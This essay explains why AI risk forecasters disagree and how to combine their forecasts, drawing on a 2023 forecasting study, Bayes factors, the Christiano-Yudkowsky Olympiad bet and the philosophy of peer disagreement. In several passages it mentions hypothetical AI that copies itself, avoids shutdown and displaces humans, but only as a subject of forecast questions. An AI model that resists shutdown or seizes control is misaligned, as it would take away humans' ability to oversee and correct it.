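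To judge how informative the event is, we need a measure of her uncertainty. The scoring is logarithmic, so a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can count for more than one from 15% to 18%. Entropy gives the uncertainty attached to a probability p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

It is 1 bit at 50%, where a person has no idea, and zero at 0% or 100%. For this participant:

- now, at 25%, her uncertainty is 0.811 bits
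- if the event happens, at 6.2%, it will be 0.335 bits
- if it doesn't, at 29.7%, it will be 0.878 bits
- on average, it will be 0.2 × 0.335 + 0.8 × 0.878 = 0.769 bits

She expects to lose 0.042 of her 0.811 bits of uncertainty, or about 5%. A question that settled whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. Half of the concerned participants had at least one crux that scored 5% or better, and half of the sceptics had one that scored nearly 10% or better. These scores are for each person's own best question, which might not reduce an opponent's uncertainty at all.

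A related score measures how much closer the answer to a question would bring two people's views. The best shared crux was whether METR, or a group like it, would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced models could work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the outside world. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

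The organisers ranked every possible pair of participants by the share of their disagreement that this question would remove. The middle pair was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group (both names are aliases).

| What METR concludes | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Models have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
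| Models lack them | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would move further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more. The gap shrinks on average only because both think METR probably won't find these abilities, and a negative result would reassure Yael. Weighting the two outcomes by their combined probability for the finding, about 22%, gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on their logarithmic scale, put the reduction at 5.35% and the remaining gap at 21.48 points. On either calculation, the best question anyone found in eight weeks would close about a twentieth of the gap, and it may not have an answer until the end of 2030.

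Blake cared less than the typical sceptic. The median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found these abilities, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that happening. Anyone with a forecast that low has to expect that most evidence won't raise it much. It would be inconsistent for someone at 0.1% to give more than a 10% chance to learning something that would take them to 1%, because a 10% chance of ending up at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

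Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would have changed their forecast at all on learning that US growth had averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030, or that AI had written several published review articles and top-ten phone apps by itself. The wording was part of the problem, since 4% growth wouldn't be very surprising even without AI, given that the US economy grew that fast in the late 1990s.

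Participants also disagreed about whether some events would make catastrophe more or less likely. One such event was the world economy growing by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, which is about the closest the study came to asking about a fast takeoff. The median probability was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference, with both groups split. Some took explosive growth as a sign that humans had learned to control powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. So even if such growth happened, they would still disagree about the risk.

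It's doubtful how well people can predict their own reactions. One question concerned two separate incidents in which AI killed large and growing numbers of people. Concerned participants' median forecast of catastrophe after such incidents was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17%, below their starting forecast, when they spent an hour. They also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but several then cut their forecasts because of the new political interest in AI. The 5% figure depends on answers like these, and it covers only one question at a time. The groups might move closer together than any single crux suggests if several surprising things happened by 2030, but nobody asked them about combinations.

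### The years 2045 and 2450

The groups agreed more about the distant future. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes over the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being.

| When a very bad outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
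| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

Concerned participants expected most of the danger to come in the first few decades and then be over, one way or another, while the sceptics spread it over centuries. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing.

The participants also gave a year by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the world, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

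The 405-year gap is striking because both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. So most of the disagreement is about what happens after AI becomes roughly as capable as people. The concerned participants expected AI to take control of events within a few decades, while the sceptics seem to have expected humans to keep running the world for centuries alongside powerful AI. Christiano and Yudkowsky, by comparison, disagree about whether the transition takes years or much less.

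The sceptics expected such a long delay partly because they thought some tasks would keep needing people, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that robots would lag well behind software. They also doubted that reading text could teach an AI everything it needed. They gave a 20% chance that someone would build powerful AI by 2100 but society would not use it widely, because of its cost or a collective decision to hold back. Concerned participants gave this a 4% chance.

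We can't treat 2450 as the sceptics' date for superhuman AI, though, because AI could far exceed human ability without displacing anyone if it still did what people told it. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never". A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study asked whether the question covered people who chose to follow the advice of AI that served them well, or people who slowly turned themselves into machines. Participants may have made different assumptions about these cases. The Institute lists the sceptics' long wait between powerful AI and displacement as a topic for further research.

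### What the Olympiad bet could show

Evidence can only separate two views if they gave it different probabilities beforehand. The Bayes factor measures that difference. It is the probability of the observation on one view divided by its probability on the other, and it works on odds:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

If one forecaster was certain an event would happen and another gave it a 1% chance, its occurrence favors the first forecaster by a factor of 100, and the second will find it very hard to explain away. If both gave it about the same chance, the factor is close to 1 and they will learn almost nothing about who is right, however dramatic the event.

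When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2021, they wanted to bet on their disagreement but had trouble finding an event to which they would give clearly different odds. Christiano expects present trends to continue into the transition, while Yudkowsky expects a sudden change at a late stage and has no strong view about the years before it. Those years would therefore look much the same whichever of them is right. They differ most about the takeoff itself, but if Yudkowsky is right about that, no one will be alive to settle the bet.

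Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. If abilities can arrive in jumps, AI is more likely to win a gold medal earlier than expected. The Manifold prediction market question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* quotes the terms Christiano set out in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the single hardest problem at one of them. In both cases, developers had to have built the AI before the contest. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at more than 16%.

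Yudkowsky won in the last year of the bet. In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Yudkowsky's probability of 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so the Bayes factor is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. Christiano had said in advance that this outcome would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is equivalent to a factor of 2. The factor would be a little larger if Yudkowsky's real probability was well above 16%.

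If an onlooker thinks one of the two men must be right about takeoff, and takes each man's medal forecast to be what his view implies, a factor of 2 should shift the onlooker's opinion very little.

| Probability that Yudkowsky is right | After a gold medal | If there had been no gold medal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 9% |
| 50% | 67% | 48% |
| 90% | 95% | 89% |

Someone with no opinion moves from 50% to 67%. Two onlookers who start at 10% and 90% are 80 points apart before the contest and about 77 points apart after it. Moving the first of them to 90% would require multiplying the odds by 81, which would take seven independent surprises of this size, all in Yudkowsky's favour. Both men also thought a medal was unlikely. Most bets on long shots like this one end without the event happening, and the loser then has very little reason to change his mind, because the two men's probabilities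 for that outcome, 92% and 84%, are so close.

The factor of 2 is uncertain. Christiano had revised his guesses a good deal after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. If he had ended up at 12% instead of 8%, the factor would have been 1.3. He remarks in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) that neither man had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

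Luck also affected the result. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything any AI had solved. If the fifth problem had been slightly harder, equally able models could have missed gold. The models won gold at the 2025 IMO but failed the hardest problem, so the same performance would count for Yudkowsky if the question were about winning gold and for Christiano if it were about solving the hardest problem.

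Christiano also wrote that the medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. That would again double the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, but this time on a question about timelines. An early medal is a reason for everyone to expect powerful AI sooner, so people on both sides of the takeoff debate can bring their dates forward without getting any closer to agreeing on how sudden the change will be.

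### How forecasters read the evidence of 2026

The medal was only indirect evidence about takeoff. METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate was much more direct, because Anthropic uses AI to build AI.

A doubled pace is only modest evidence for a fast takeoff, because Christiano, who holds the gradual view, also expects AI to speed up research well before anything dramatic happens. He thinks people will put each slightly better system to work as soon as they have it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who expects a fast takeoff would have given an 80% chance that the pace would double by now, and a gradualist 50%. The Bayes factor is then 1.6, which is lower than the Olympiad's and would raise an undecided person's probability of a fast takeoff from 50% to 62%.

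The two views differ about whether the speed-up will feed on itself, and early data can hardly show whether it will. In the feedback model with β = 1 and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes 4.5 months, the second doubling takes 3.9 months if r is 1.2 and 5.2 months if r is 0.8. That difference of less than six weeks would be hard to detect, since METR's own range for the increase in pace ran from 1.3 to 3. The tenth doubling takes about six weeks if r is 1.2 and about 16 months if r is 0.8, a difference that would be easy to detect. But if r is 1.2, the ten doublings take only a little over two years, so the clear evidence would come shortly before the outcome people wanted to forecast.

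Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Forecasters who expect a gradual takeoff can point to the shortfall, while those who expect a fast one can answer that the loop seems to be getting stronger. Both describe the estimate correctly, but they still disagree about whether the loop will keep getting stronger, as they did before the estimate.

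Naam thinks the benchmarks overstate what AI can do at real work. If he is right, scores could keep rising steeply whether or not research was about to accelerate, so rising scores are weak evidence about takeoff. Somebody who trusts the benchmarks will see the same scores as strong evidence. Another record score won't bring the two closer to agreement, because they disagree about how to interpret it.

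Anthropic redacted so much of METR's evidence that readers' responses to the estimate also depended on whether they trusted METR. Those who already thought its methods sound had reason to revise their views a lot, but the rest were left with an estimate whose main support they couldn't inspect.

### Different starting points and long arguments

The simplest explanation for the 2023 deadlock is that the groups began too far apart. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from an earlier arrival of a more intelligent species, when humans spread across the continents and many large mammals died out on most of them. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while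 the concerned participants thought it was that people would live safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

To move from a forecast of 0.1% (odds of 1 to 999) to 25% (odds of 1 to 3), a sceptic would need evidence 333 times more probable on the concerned view than on the sceptical one (a Bayes factor of 333). That would take more than eight results as informative as the Olympiad medal, all pointing the same way. For the median sceptic, a METR finding that models could copy themselves and escape shutdown would have a Bayes factor of about ten. Conversation contains much less evidence than that, so it isn't surprising that eight weeks of it moved people so little. Aumann's theorem, which says that ideal reasoners can't knowingly go on disagreeing, applies only to people who start from the same prior.

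People's priors differ partly because they structure the argument differently. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi pointed out that sceptics usually list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people do the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

The choice alone can determine the answer. Suppose four independent steps, such as solving the alignment problem or getting companies to be careful, each have a 30% chance of going wrong.

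- If catastrophe requires all four to go wrong, its probability is 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%.
- If survival requires all four to go right, its probability is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, which leaves 76% for catastrophe.

Two people can agree on the probability of every step and still end up at 0.8% and 76% if they disagree about whether one success is enough to save everyone or one failure is enough to doom them. The probabilities of the individual steps don't settle that question. Real cases fall somewhere in between, and the steps aren't independent, since a government that takes AI seriously is more likely to get several of them right. But each side in the study tended to find its own way of combining the steps natural, and each accused the other of relying on a long chain of unlikely events.

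The groups also put different weight on theory. The median participant in each group gave a 5% chance that, by 2030, there would be a theoretical solution to the alignment problem that most people who had thought carefully about it agreed should work. If that happened, the median concerned participant would cut the risk of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change their estimate. Theoretical arguments for danger had hardly worried the sceptics, who wanted evidence of AI actually doing something dangerous, so a theoretical argument for safety gave them no reason to worry less.

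Yudkowsky had met this objection in 2008, when he and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson came to think they were stuck on which abstractions a forecaster may use. He argued that new abstractions are very easy to invent, so people thinking about the distant future should rely on ones, such as economists' accounts of past growth, that have already worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that an AI redesigning itself had no close precedent among those cases, so he had to reason from how such a process would work. Each man could keep producing the kind of argument he favoured, but the other had already given a reason to discount it.

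Of the explanations so far, different starting points and different trust in theory fit the 2023 study best. The idea that forecasts diverge only late fits less well, because the two sides disagreed about many events due by 2030. Concerned participants put the chance that the US government would require tests of AI before release at 80%, while sceptics put it at 10%. But most of these events, whichever way they turned out, would have left the participants almost as far apart on catastrophe. Late divergence fits takeoff better, because forecasts that differ enormously for the tenth doubling of software can be nearly identical for the second.

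Most of the study's questions will have answers by 2030, and one group may prove much better at forecasting the near future. The crux scores don't include this kind of evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open how much people should then trust that group's forecasts about 2100.

### Whose change of mind counts

Social influence is harder to judge. Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would put the probability of extinction from AI at 5% or more, up from about 0.4% in 2022. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano, would say that their estimate of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25%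 to 6%, while the median sceptic's would stay the same. One sceptic said that those researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they didn't convince him now, he wasn't sure why a change in their views should.

This could be conformity, with people adjusting their beliefs to fit in with friends and colleagues, but it could also be sensible. If a careful person who shares your standards changes her mind, she has probably seen evidence that would change yours. Rosenberg and colleagues think the sensible explanation is more likely, but their data can't distinguish between the two. Trust was not quite symmetrical. The concerned participants would have learned something if superforecasters had changed their minds, though much less than if alignment researchers had.

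Either explanation has much the same effect on the debate. Most people can't assess a model of AI research or a redacted study themselves, so they wait for experts they trust to interpret it. When those experts disagree about a result, two equally well-informed groups can draw different conclusions from it.

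## What other people's disagreement should do to your forecast

When equally well-informed people disagree with a forecaster, she learns that someone careful, possibly herself, has made a mistake. Philosophers and economists have argued for decades about how far she should move her forecast toward theirs. Much of the argument goes back to a theorem that seems to rule out lasting disagreement.

### Aumann's theorem

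Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people who start from the same prior must give an event the same probability if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge, even if they have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's probability, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start out thinking every bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. If one gets heads and the other tails, the first now puts the probability of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the second puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

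Agreement takes longer if neither knows how many tosses the other has made. A forecast of 2/3 could come from one head or from three heads and a tail, and a forecast of 1/3 from one tail or from three tails and a head. Each may therefore suspect that the other's number rests on a single toss and give it less weight. But if they keep revising and announcing their new numbers, the theorem implies that they will end up agreeing.

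Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Suppose a dealer draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and two players want the probability that it is the 1 or the 4. The first player learns only whether the card is in the lower or the upper pair, and the second learns only whether it is the 4. If it is the 1, the first player's probability is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number without hearing it, but the second player thinks the card might be the 3, in which case the first player wouldn't know her number. If they announce their numbers in turn, he learns from her 1/3 that the card isn't the 4. He would then drop to zero if it were the 3, so when he stays at 1/2, she learns that it is the 1 or the 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

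AI forecasters often don't meet the common-knowledge condition, because many have never discussed their numbers with the people they disagree with, or don't trust those people. Kokotajlo and Lifland work together and come much closer to meeting it, but their medians still differ.

The common prior fails more clearly, as the different starting points of the two groups in the 2023 study show.

Lederman (2015), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, lists four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his statement of the theorem leaves out. One is that it is common knowledge that both people update by the rules of probability. Forecasters rarely assume this about each other. Aumann himself noticed that people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic biases.

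So the theorem doesn't show that AI forecasters are irrational, but it does limit the explanations for a disagreement that lasts through years of open discussion. The main ones left are that the two sides started from different priors or that each thinks the other has reasoned badly.

### Whether a different prior is an excuse

Forecasters could simply accept that their priors differ. Morris (1995) asked why economists accepted that people have personal tastes but were reluctant to let them have personal probabilities. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, gave a reason for this reluctance: people have beliefs about where their priors came from.

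Hanson asks each person to imagine a time before she had any prior, when she was still uncertain which one she would get. He calls her pre-rational if, on learning which priors she and everyone else would receive, she would have adopted her own:

q(E | everyone's priors) = p(E)

Here p is her actual prior, q is her imagined earlier belief, and E is any event. The condition requires her to think that her prior would have favoured E only in situations where E was more likely. She must also think that other people's priors give her no further information about E once she knows her own.

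Hanson imagines two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. If each thinks they could just as easily have had the other's priors, whatever the size of the universe, they can't both keep their own. The same goes for a brother and sister who differ only because one inherited a gene for optimism, since which of them inherited it doesn't depend on whether optimism is justified.

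An AI forecaster may know that she expects a fast takeoff partly because her first job was in AI safety, and that she would probably expect a slow one if she had trained as a growth economist. Her choice of job had nothing to do with how fast AI will improve. By Hanson's argument, she can keep what she learned in the job, because that is information, but she has no good reason to keep the starting point that came with it. The same applies to an economist who expects a slow takeoff partly because of his training.

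*Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* discusses an objection by Wei Dai, in which a programmer flips a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two-thirds or one-third of the time. To meet Hanson's pre-rationality condition, the robot would have to think that the programmer's flip was good evidence about all other coins, which is absurd. The robot can obey the laws of probability and still fail the condition, and Hanson doesn't say how it should repair its prior. The essay agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot, but has no solution either.

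Hanson's argument is more convincing as a reason to distrust your own prior than as a guide to choosing a better one. He suggests that a person might keep a prior based on average human attitudes, but forecasters have no agreed average to use.

### How much weight a peer deserves

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that a forecaster should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as her own. He defines a peer as someone she would have expected, before thinking the question through, to be as likely as she is to be right if they disagreed.

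Elga's main argument concerns two friends who judge a long series of horse races and never find out the results. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them is 70% confident that she is right. After a hundred disagreements, she will believe that she got about 70 right and her friend about 30. She will conclude that she is the better judge, though all she has done is compare her opinions with his. Elga thinks this conclusion is absurd, and that she should therefore have been 50% confident each time.

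Circumstances can change how much weight to give each person's judgment. Someone who knew beforehand that her friend judges badly in hot weather can trust herself more on a hot day. If two friends split a modest restaurant bill and one calculates $28 each while the other calculates $280, the first can be fairly sure the mistake isn't hers, because she would have said in advance that an insane-looking answer is usually wrong.

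A forecaster who disagrees with a friend can't use the disputed reasoning to conclude that the friend is less reliable. Elga takes this rule from David Christensen, who requires people to judge explanations of a disagreement independently of the issue in dispute. Without a rule like this, anyone could dismiss any opponent for reaching the wrong answer. Someone who expects a fast takeoff can discount a critic for not having read the research on r, but not for thinking that r is below 1.

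Elga argues that his view still allows firm opinions on controversial questions, because such questions come in clusters. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even before considering abortion, she wouldn't expect Beth to judge it as reliably as she would herself.

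Likewise, forecasters who disagree about takeoff speed often disagree about whether benchmarks measure real ability and whether experiments need more chips. They may therefore not count each other as peers, in which case Elga's rule would let them keep most of their confidence. Kokotajlo and Lifland agree on nearly everything else, so under the same rule they would have to give up much more of theirs.

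Elga's rule requires the least deference between people who disagree most, which is odd for a rule about humility. He accepts that people will defer most to those who already think like them, though he says his view still requires far more deference than most people show. A newcomer with no opinions about benchmarks or chips doesn't have Ann's reason to discount anyone, so she should defer more than the experts do.

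Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view ignores what the evidence supports. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 20%, and one person gives 20% while the other gives 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, although the first person had judged the evidence correctly. Kelly also imagines two people who misread evidence that supports only 30% and give 70% and 90%. Under the equal weight view, it is reasonable for them to believe 80% once they have settled on it.

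On Kelly's total evidence view, other people's opinions are further evidence to add to the original evidence. A mathematician who has found a valid proof should become less confident when a colleague rejects it, and much less confident when many colleagues reject it independently, but should still give the proof some weight. When the original evidence is weak and there are many independent opinions, the opinions outweigh it, and Kelly's view gives nearly the same answer as Elga's.

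Kelly's view seems the better account of what makes a forecast reasonable, but it is harder to apply, because each person in the example thinks they are the one who read the evidence correctly. The choice between the two views matters less than usual for takeoff, because the direct evidence is so thin that a forecaster should take other people's opinions seriously on either view. On a narrower question, such as how fast algorithms improved after 2020, someone who has checked the data can reasonably adjust their forecast much less when others disagree.

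The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Capable philosophers reject it, so anyone who follows it consistently should not be certain of it.

### Broad timelines and the case against modesty

Toby Ord applies something close to Elga's reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He thinks lasting disagreement among experts should lead most people to adopt a broad distribution instead of siding with either the short-timelines or the long-timelines camp. He argues that to justify a narrow range, a forecaster would have to think it very unlikely that some of her peers see things more clearly than she does, when this happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

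Ord's second reason is that the experts' own distributions are already broad. He imagines a policymaker who understands Kokotajlo's forecast and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that the forecast is more informative than "no idea" suggests, but thinks "no idea" is a much better summary than "four years".

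His own forecast is for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if its goals were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. He gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI will arrive within five years.

Ord's argument is strong for anyone who can't independently tell which experts are right. It is less help in deciding where the middle of the distribution should go. Kokotajlo's forecast, which Ord also calls broad, had a median of 2030, eight years before Ord's. The milestones differ somewhat, but the two forecasts still have very different implications for a five-year plan. The "half the time" claim also depends on the experts being peers, so a forecaster with good reason to trust some of them more can narrow her range.

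Yudkowsky thinks people often have strong reason to believe they can know better than those who disagree with them. When someone has such a reason, other people's disbelief is little evidence against her view. He has written at length against "modest epistemology", the habit of treating one's own reasoning as no more reliable than anyone else's and deferring accordingly. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes him as holding that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so people don't have to abandon a belief just because they find some bias in its origin.

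The history of AI forecasting gives some reason to be wary of deferring to the average forecast. Ord reproduces a graph in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Anyone who adopted the average at the start and kept it would now be far from the crowd's current forecast. A dissenter who expected AGI much sooner looks wiser today, though AGI hasn't arrived and the crowd could be wrong again.

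It is hard to decide what counts as a strong reason. Yudkowsky and Hanson each had one in 2008, yet they drew incompatible conclusions about whether a single AI project could outgrow the world. If anyone with a strong reason may ignore those who disagree, each man could ignore the other, and at least one would be wrong. How strong each man finds his own reason doesn't help an onlooker choose between them. Yudkowsky did win the Olympiad bet, but that shifts the odds in his favor by only a factor of two.

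A reason for departing from the experts is more useful if other people can check it. The critics of *Bio Anchors* and of the *AI 2027* model pointed to assumptions that any reader could look up, and they didn't need to be better forecasters than the people they criticised. Someone who finds a specific error in an expert forecast can depart from that forecast by about as much as the error affects it. Someone who hasn't found one is safer following Ord's advice than trusting a feeling of insight.

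### Rules for combining forecasts

Ord says a forecaster could do a lot worse than mixing the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. The usual way to do this is a linear pool, which averages the probabilities that the forecasters give to each outcome. With equal weights, its spread follows a simple rule:

variance of the pool = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

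Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2050, each with a standard deviation of 4 years. If the two forecasts are pooled with equal weight, the pooled variance is the average of their variances (16) plus the variance of their means (100). That gives 116, or a standard deviation of almost 11 years. If each forecaster had a standard deviation of 20 years instead, the pooled standard deviation would be about 22. Disagreement therefore widens the pooled forecast a lot when the individual forecasts are narrow, but very little when they are already broad.

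The pool's mean is 2040 in both cases, but when the two forecasts are narrow (and bell-shaped), the pooled chance of arrival between 2038 and 2042 is only 2%, because neither forecaster thinks those years are likely. Reporting the pool as "around 2040" would therefore describe a view that neither of them holds.

The choice of rule matters even more for the probability of a single event. At the end of the 2023 study, the median sceptic put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant put it at 20%. The simple average is about 10%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives about 1.7%. The two odds are about 1 to 832 and 1 to 4, and the square root of 832 × 4 is about 58, so the pooled odds are about 1 to 58.

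| Sceptic's forecast, pooled with 20% | Simple average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (the highest sceptic) | 11% | 6.7% |
| 0.12% (the median sceptic) | 10% | 1.7% |
| 0.0001% (the lowest sceptic) | 10% | 0.05% |

The simple average is almost the same whether the sceptic is moderate or extreme. It suits someone who thinks one of the two forecasts is right but has no idea which. The geometric mean suits someone who sees both forecasts as noisy readings of the same evidence, with errors about equally likely to go either way on the odds scale. But one wildly overconfident person can pull the geometric mean almost to zero.

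The rules also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose both participants agree that some finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. They get 53% if they average their forecasts and then update, but 36% if they each update and then average, because the second order ignores that the finding is also a reason to give more weight to the participant who thought catastrophe more likely. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) finds a similar dependence on order in Elga's framework.

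The geometric mean of odds gives 15% in either order, but unlike the simple average, it can produce probabilities that don't add up. If one forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each of the next two decades and another gives it 2% in each, the geometric mean is 6.7% for each decade but 14.3%, instead of 13.3%, for the two together.

Giving forecasters equal weight doesn't determine how to combine their forecasts. Kelly takes equal weight to mean that people at 50% and 10% should both move to 30%, the simple average, whereas the geometric mean of their odds would give 25%. Elga says his view doesn't in general call for averaging. In *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?*, Jehle and Fitelson (2009) found that the most obvious ways to make the view precise are untenable. A pooled forecast of 10% or 1.7% therefore reflects the choice of pooling rule as well as the forecasters' opinions.

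### Forecasters who share their errors

Pooling forecasts works best when forecasters make different mistakes, which then partly cancel out. Elga thinks one person's judgement should count for very little against that of 99 peers, if the peers reached their conclusions independently. The mathematician in Kelly's example likewise takes care that his colleagues don't influence each other.

AI forecasters influence each other and use the same sources. Many rely on METR's measurements, and if its November estimate was wrong, everyone who changed a forecast because of it moved in the wrong direction together. Economists who model takeoff also use the same feedback equation and the same few estimates of r.

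If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, their average is as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent forecasters:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten forecasters with a correlation of 0.5 this is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8.

| Correlation between errors | What ten forecasters are worth | The most any number could be worth |
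|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters provide less information than two independent ones. Nobody can measure the correlation for takeoff forecasts until there are outcomes to compare them with, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The table shows that even a modest correlation removes much of the benefit of consulting many forecasters, and that one forecaster with different sources can add more information than dozens who share the usual ones.

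Shared errors also make the experts look more reliable than they are, because their forecasts differ only by the errors they don't share. Suppose each of the ten is typically off by 10 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Their forecasts will then have a standard deviation of about 7 years. Someone who assumed the errors were independent would divide that by the square root of ten and expect the average forecast to be off by about 2 years, but its typical error is about 7. Anyone who bases an interval on how much experts disagree should therefore widen it to allow for errors the experts may share.

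### Publishing a forecast before deferring

Forecasts also become correlated when forecasters defer to each other. Suppose three people independently estimate probabilities of 40%, 10% and 10%, which average 20%. The first publishes 40%. The second averages her own 10% with his forecast and publishes 25%. The third averages his 10% with both published numbers and also publishes 25%. A reader who averages the three published forecasts gets 30%, because the first person's opinion now gets two-thirds of the weight. The published forecasts are also closer together than the original estimates.

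Each person behaved sensibly, but together they produced a deference cascade, in which people defer to opinions that were already partly based on deferring to others. Some AI forecasters avoid adding to one by publishing roughly the forecast they would make if they ignored other people's views. They may keep a second forecast, which takes those views into account, for their own decisions. The second forecast is usually wider than the published one, and its median tends to be later if the forecaster expects AI unusually soon.

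A forecast that leaves out other people's views is more useful to a reader who wants to combine several forecasts, while one that takes them into account is more useful to a reader who wants to know what the forecaster would bet on. The two are hard to separate completely, since most people in the field formed their views by talking to each other. If a forecaster doesn't say which kind she has published, a reader may adjust for other people's views when she has already done so, or mistake a forecast that deliberately leaves them out for her considered judgement.

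## What widening an interval does to a forecast

A forecaster who learns that well-informed people disagree with her will often respond by giving a wider interval. Her probabilities still have to add up to 100%, so if she lowers the probability of outcomes in the middle of her forecast, she has to raise the probability of others. To do this she needs a centre, which stays fixed as the rest of the forecast spreads out, and a scale, which determines what counts as an equal distance on either side of the centre.

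### The arithmetic of a doubled interval

Suppose a forecaster's prediction for AGI has a median of 10 years from now and an 80% interval of 4 to 25 years. The ends of the interval are the median divided by 2.5 and multiplied by 2.5, so the interval is symmetrical in ratios. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, the waiting time has a log-normal distribution. Forecasters often use this distribution because it excludes negative values.

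An 80% interval on a bell curve extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 2.5 ÷ 1.28, or about 0.715. The chance of arrival within t years is

Φ(ln(t/10) ÷ 0.715)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. Three years is 1.68 standard deviations below the median, which gives a chance of about 5%.

Now she doubles the standard deviation on the log scale to 1.43 and keeps the median the same. The interval then runs from 1.6 years (10 ÷ 6.25) to 62.5 years (10 × 6.25). Three years is only 0.84 standard deviations below the median, so the chance of arrival by then rises to 20%.

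| | Original | Spread doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 80% interval | 4 to 25 years | 1.6 to 62 years |
| Arrival within 3 years | 5% | 20% |
| Arrival in 5 to 20 years | 67% | 37% |
| More than 50 years | 1% | 13% |
| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| Mean | 13 years | 28 years |
| Likeliest single moment | 6 years | 1.3 years |

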